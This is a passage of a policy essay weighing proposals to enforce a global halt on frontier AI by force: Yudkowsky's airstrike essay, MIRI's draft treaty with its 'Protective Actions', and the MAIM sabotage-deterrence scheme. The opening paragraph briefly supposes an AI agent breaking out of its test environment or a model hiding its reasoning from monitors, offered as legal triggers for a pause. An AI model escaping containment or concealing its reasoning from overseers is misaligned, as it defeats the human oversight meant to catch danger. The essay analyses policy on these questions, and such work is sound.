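Legislators could avoid arguing about dates by tying the power to observable events. An agent that breaks out of its test environment, or a model that hides its reasoning from monitors, could trigger a short pause without proof that catastrophe is near. The pause would end when independent testers confirmed a repair, or after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it. The testers could not be the company's own staff, because a company that must pause whenever its tests find a problem has a reason to test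 less.

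## Proposals to enforce an AI halt by force

A US law can stop only the companies that US officials can reach. People who believe superintelligence would kill everyone no matter where it was built therefore want a halt in every country. Some also want governments to be ready to enforce it with military force.

### Yudkowsky's essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and had warned about superintelligence for some twenty years, refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter asked for too little.

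Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exemption for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange.

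Some critics accused Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes on datacentres, which he had not done. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) wrote that he supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first and that a conventional missile would be enough. He would accept the risk that the country under attack retaliates with nuclear weapons. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made the more serious objection, that he was asking readers to fear hypothetical deaths from AI more than a nuclear war his policy might cause.

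### The draft treaty

MIRI later put these demands into legal language. One version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a second version that November. The main limits are the same in both, and the drafters describe the numbers as best guesses:

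- No country may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Countries must ban research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- A country must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's council calling for an inspection.

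The two versions differ in who is in charge. In the first, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. In the second, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree.

Article XII, on enforcement, applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, whether or not they have joined the treaty, is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Any party may then take "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft justifies this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

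A Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The acting state must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards. The parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it.

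Arms control agreements usually leave threats of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think the ban depends on it, and because a written rule can include limits on its misuse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead proposes deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

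The scheme needs no treaty and no general halt. States would keep developing AI and competing, as long as none raced to superintelligence alone. The forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes Hendrycks and his co-authors as calling physical attacks on datacentres "likely unnecessary", but accepting that in dire circumstances states might turn to wider hostilities.

| | Yudkowsky's 2023 essay | MIRI's draft treaty | Hendrycks and colleagues |
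|---|---|---|---|
| What would trigger force | A country outside the ban builds a large chip cluster | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence | A rival tries to dominate the others through AI |
| Who would decide | The allied governments | Any one party, with a review afterwards | Each rival for itself |
| Would AI development stop? | Yes, except perhaps for some biology | Yes, above set limits | No |
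| When the threat of force ends | Never, while the ban lasts | Never, even for countries that leave | No set end |

### The case for enforcement

The argument for using force starts from the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will probably die. If so, a ban that covers only most countries fails, because a datacentre in any other country is just as deadly. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't propose a general halt, also doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary one, since their armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt.

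Yudkowsky argues that a well-known threat rarely has to be carried out. He compares the ban to tax law, which is ultimately backed by force that people avoid by knowing the rules and paying. He wants the force behind the ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He thinks soft language can be dangerous because wars often begin when one side fails to foresee what the other will do. One of his examples is Hitler, who by some accounts misread polite British warnings about Poland in 1939.

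Yudkowsky also has a good historical precedent. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. The bomb spread much more slowly than pessimists feared, with inspectors and treaties and no dictatorship. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the world survived the nuclear regime's failures, when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs. By the AI treaty drafters' own reasoning, the world might not survive even one failure of an AI ban.

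Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, reported that the 20-year-old accused of the attack had written about "our impending extinction". Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that such violence could not even achieve its own aim, because AI research would continue after the loss of any one executive, researcher or company.

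If stopping one company changes almost nothing, as he argues, then destroying one datacentre while the others keep running would also change almost nothing. Yudkowsky accepts this, and describes the airstrike as a way to protect a ban that already works everywhere else. His proposal therefore doesn't support a government that wants to bomb a rival's datacentres today while its own companies keep building AI.

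All of this depends on the first claim. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it rests on several open questions. Scher and colleagues try to rely on a weaker claim. They cite experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. That is a strong argument for inspections and limits, but whether it also justifies a particular attack depends on the evidence about the target.

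### Who judges the evidence?

Under the treaty, the party that wants to attack judges the evidence itself. Sending inspectors requires a council vote, but a military strike doesn't. The treaty provides for an inspection within 24 hours but doesn't list one among the steps that should come before force. A proper test in Iraq needed months, while a much quicker one would often be available here, and a party could lawfully skip it by calling the situation time-sensitive. Since the drafters think AI threats develop very fast, almost any situation might qualify.

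The state using force has to publicly state its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but it doesn't have to give its evidence. An official who had read the doubtful parts of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could have written such a statement without mentioning them.

Reviewers would assess a strike only after it had happened. A 15-member council might condemn an unjustified strike by a great power, but it would struggle to impose remedies such as sanctions or more monitoring. If the council consisted only of the United States and China and decided by consensus, either country could apparently block any finding against itself.

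Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty sets deadlines of hours and days so that parties can wait for a ruling, and that no text can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The second point is true, but it doesn't justify authorising force in advance. The drafters could allow force only after an inspection or a refusal to admit inspectors, and require the acting state to show the council its evidence and any dissents from its own agencies. A country outside the treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors, but it could still be asked.

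MAIM has no outside body to review the evidence, so each government relies on its own spies to decide whether a rival's project is a dangerous bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial model. The same datacentre could be used for either. Analysts of the missile gap also had to guess Soviet intentions, and the armed services whose budgets depended on the threat gave the highest estimates.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe the scheme as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. But a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, without needing to know what its enemy was planning. A state that relies on sabotage has to act first, based on an estimate of the threat, so its decision is subject to every weakness of such estimates.

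### What counts as imminent?

The word "imminently" in Article XII refers to prohibited work, not to the catastrophe, so a party could act because another country was about to start a training run, even if superintelligence was still years away. The draft calls this pre-emptive, but most such attacks would be preventive in the ordinary sense, and few lawyers would accept that Article 51 covers them. Although a treaty can change its members' obligations to each other, it can't take away the rights of a country that never signed.

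The If Anyone Builds It version goes further by presuming that unauthorised AI development above the training limits is meant to create superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. So a country that trained a similar model without permission would be presumed to be trying to build a machine able to destroy humanity. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but nobody would have to show that the country had this aim.

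The presumption has a serious basis, because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and the same amount produces a more capable model every year as methods improve. A limit on size is also much easier to check than a limit on danger, and everyone can know in advance whether they are breaking it. A violation is therefore a sensible trigger for an inspection or a temporary shutdown, but it is much too far removed from the harm the limit is meant to prevent to justify war.

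### Would strikes work?

Large AI projects are easier to find than most weapons programmes because they need thousands of costly, specialised chips, most of which come from a handful of companies. The monitoring threshold also makes the limit on computation fairly hard to evade. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, just small enough to escape monitoring, would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

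That protection would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to catch the same abilities. Governments would then be looking for single machines. The treaty therefore also bans research, though its drafters admit that such bans are normally a bad idea.

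A strike can destroy chips but does little to remove the knowledge of how to build AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. Finished models are even easier to preserve because anyone can copy them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted mostly restricts training and lets existing models run. In 2025 they thought this acceptable because, as of that August, the models did not obviously seem capable of helping much towards superintelligence. They warned that a halt would become harder to enforce as AI improved. Since then AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so their assumption about existing models needs checking again.

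The threat of attack may also drive projects into hiding. The standard example is Saddam Hussein's secret nuclear programme after the Osirak raid. A government that expects a strike on its datacentres has a strong reason to build the next one where satellites can't see it, which would make inspection harder in the countries where it matters most.

Scher and colleagues list precedents for Protective Actions, including UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. These precedents show that governments have been willing to act, which is all Scher and colleagues claim, but they are poor evidence that such action works. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes, and a larger war followed within a year. Desert Fox targeted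 weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned, and the UN inspectors who left just before the bombing did not return for almost four years.

The drafters mention milder ways to enforce a ban. China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. All new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could put their main AI facilities on the territory of a third state, which could confiscate them. If existing chips were destroyed and the factories closed, a country breaking the ban might need ten years or more to rebuild, which would leave plenty of time for diplomacy. The draft leaves these measures out to keep the demands on governments small. That choice would be worth reconsidering, because each measure would make an airstrike less necessary. Some depend on hardware that engineers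 have not yet perfected, and none would bind a country that had its own chip industry and stayed outside the agreement.

### The risk of war between nuclear powers

Yudkowsky's hardest example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacentre, he would have diplomats warn it to shut the datacentre down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that "wouldn't end well for them", but he would go ahead with the strike despite the risk.

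American presidents have been more cautious, even when using force carried less risk. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, before it had a single bomb, and Bill Clinton's administration chose to negotiate with North Korea in 1994. Yudkowsky would answer that those presidents feared a new nuclear power, while he fears the death of everyone on Earth.

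Whether that answer succeeds depends on how likely this datacentre is to lead to extinction. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of removing the danger, and that a resulting nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as extinction, or about 800 million deaths if only people alive today are counted. If the datacentre is 20% likely to lead to extinction, the strike is worthwhile even if it is almost certain to cause the war. At 1%, it is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 5%, and at 0.1%, only if that chance is below 0.5%.

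The 10% that Scher and colleagues cite is the risk from all future AI development. The risk from one hidden cluster is probably far smaller, especially if it is only somewhat over the limit. An early commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the proposals deranged if the risk was about 1% and reasonable if it was above 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Both used the risk from AI as a whole to judge a measure that would, in practice, target one building.

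The treaty's promise not to retaliate is unlikely to help much. A country outside the treaty has made no such promise. A member might keep its word after losing a cluster of smuggled chips, but it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a Chinese missile strike on a datacentre in Texas because the treaty allowed it. MIRI's summary of the agreement stresses that the text is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments inspections and a way to settle disputes. Those parts would make war less likely, but they would work much the same way without Article XII's advance permission.

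### What the analysts of war expect

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered whether the race to build AI as capable as people might tempt states into preventive war. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the chance of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

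This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on states being ready to attack to prevent a monopoly. If states are unlikely to attack, the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. The finding also suggests how a leading power could misuse Article XII, by claiming that an attack to protect its own lead was meant to protect humanity. But Burdette and Demelash were studying governments that worry about the balance of power. A government that came to believe AI could cause extinction might behave differently, and there is no past case to show how.

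Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument for MAIM into three claims. For sabotage to deter, a government must see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, it must be willing to attack, and the rival must back down rather than retaliate or hide the project. If each claim is 70% likely given the ones before it, deterrence has about a one-in-three chance of working.

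Several critics would rather lower the stakes of the AI race than threaten the competitors. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made it less urgent to strike first.

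The rideout strategy would be useful under most forecasts, since it doesn't require anyone to know how close superintelligence is. But it assumes that a country can survive the disaster. Scher and colleagues, who had already answered proposals of this kind, expect some new technologies to favour the attacker, as biological weapons may, and think a superintelligence could invent dangers that nobody had prepared for. If they are right, resilience fails in the case they fear most, but if they are wrong, it is a much cheaper policy than theirs.

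*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, is known for explaining why states sometimes fight when a deal would leave both better off. A state that expects to become much stronger can't convincingly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of this problem. On this account, the treaty's inspections matter more than its threats because they could make such a promise believable.

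These analyses come from a small group of people. Karl Mueller of RAND worked on three of them: the commentary on MAIM, the rideout paper and the Perry World House collection. The analyses agree that threats of preventive attack are a poor basis for stability, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had reached that conclusion independently.

### How would it end?

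Article XII has clearer rules for when to stop than most drastic measures have had. A Protective Action must end when the treaty's technical body certifies that the prohibited work has ceased, when inspectors verify that the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. Verification is the weak point, because a country that has just lost a datacentre to a missile may refuse to admit inspectors, leaving only the attacker's own judgement. General Groves, who was in a similar position over Germany, asked for near certainty.

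The ban itself has weaker limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is a good sunset clause because an official acting alone cannot renew it. The treaty has "unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years. A country may leave on 12 months' notice if its supreme interests require it, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it leaves, other countries may attack it if it resumes prohibited work.

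Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think may take decades. They suggest some conditions for lifting it but leave the details open. The conditions include a research field with years of success at making AI systems behave as intended, and broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that anyone could learn to control such systems without building them. The proposed treaty partly addresses this by letting its council permit larger training runs for safety work, but if nobody can meet a condition under the ban, the ban would be permanent.

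The voting rules could also prolong a halt. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, Washington and Beijing must both agree to relax the limits, so either could keep the halt in place long after the other thought the danger had passed. If the halt instead expired unless both renewed it, a dispute over trade or Taiwan could end it suddenly. Both risks would be smaller if a larger council voted by majority every few years on whether to renew the halt, and existing limits stayed in force for a year after a failed vote.
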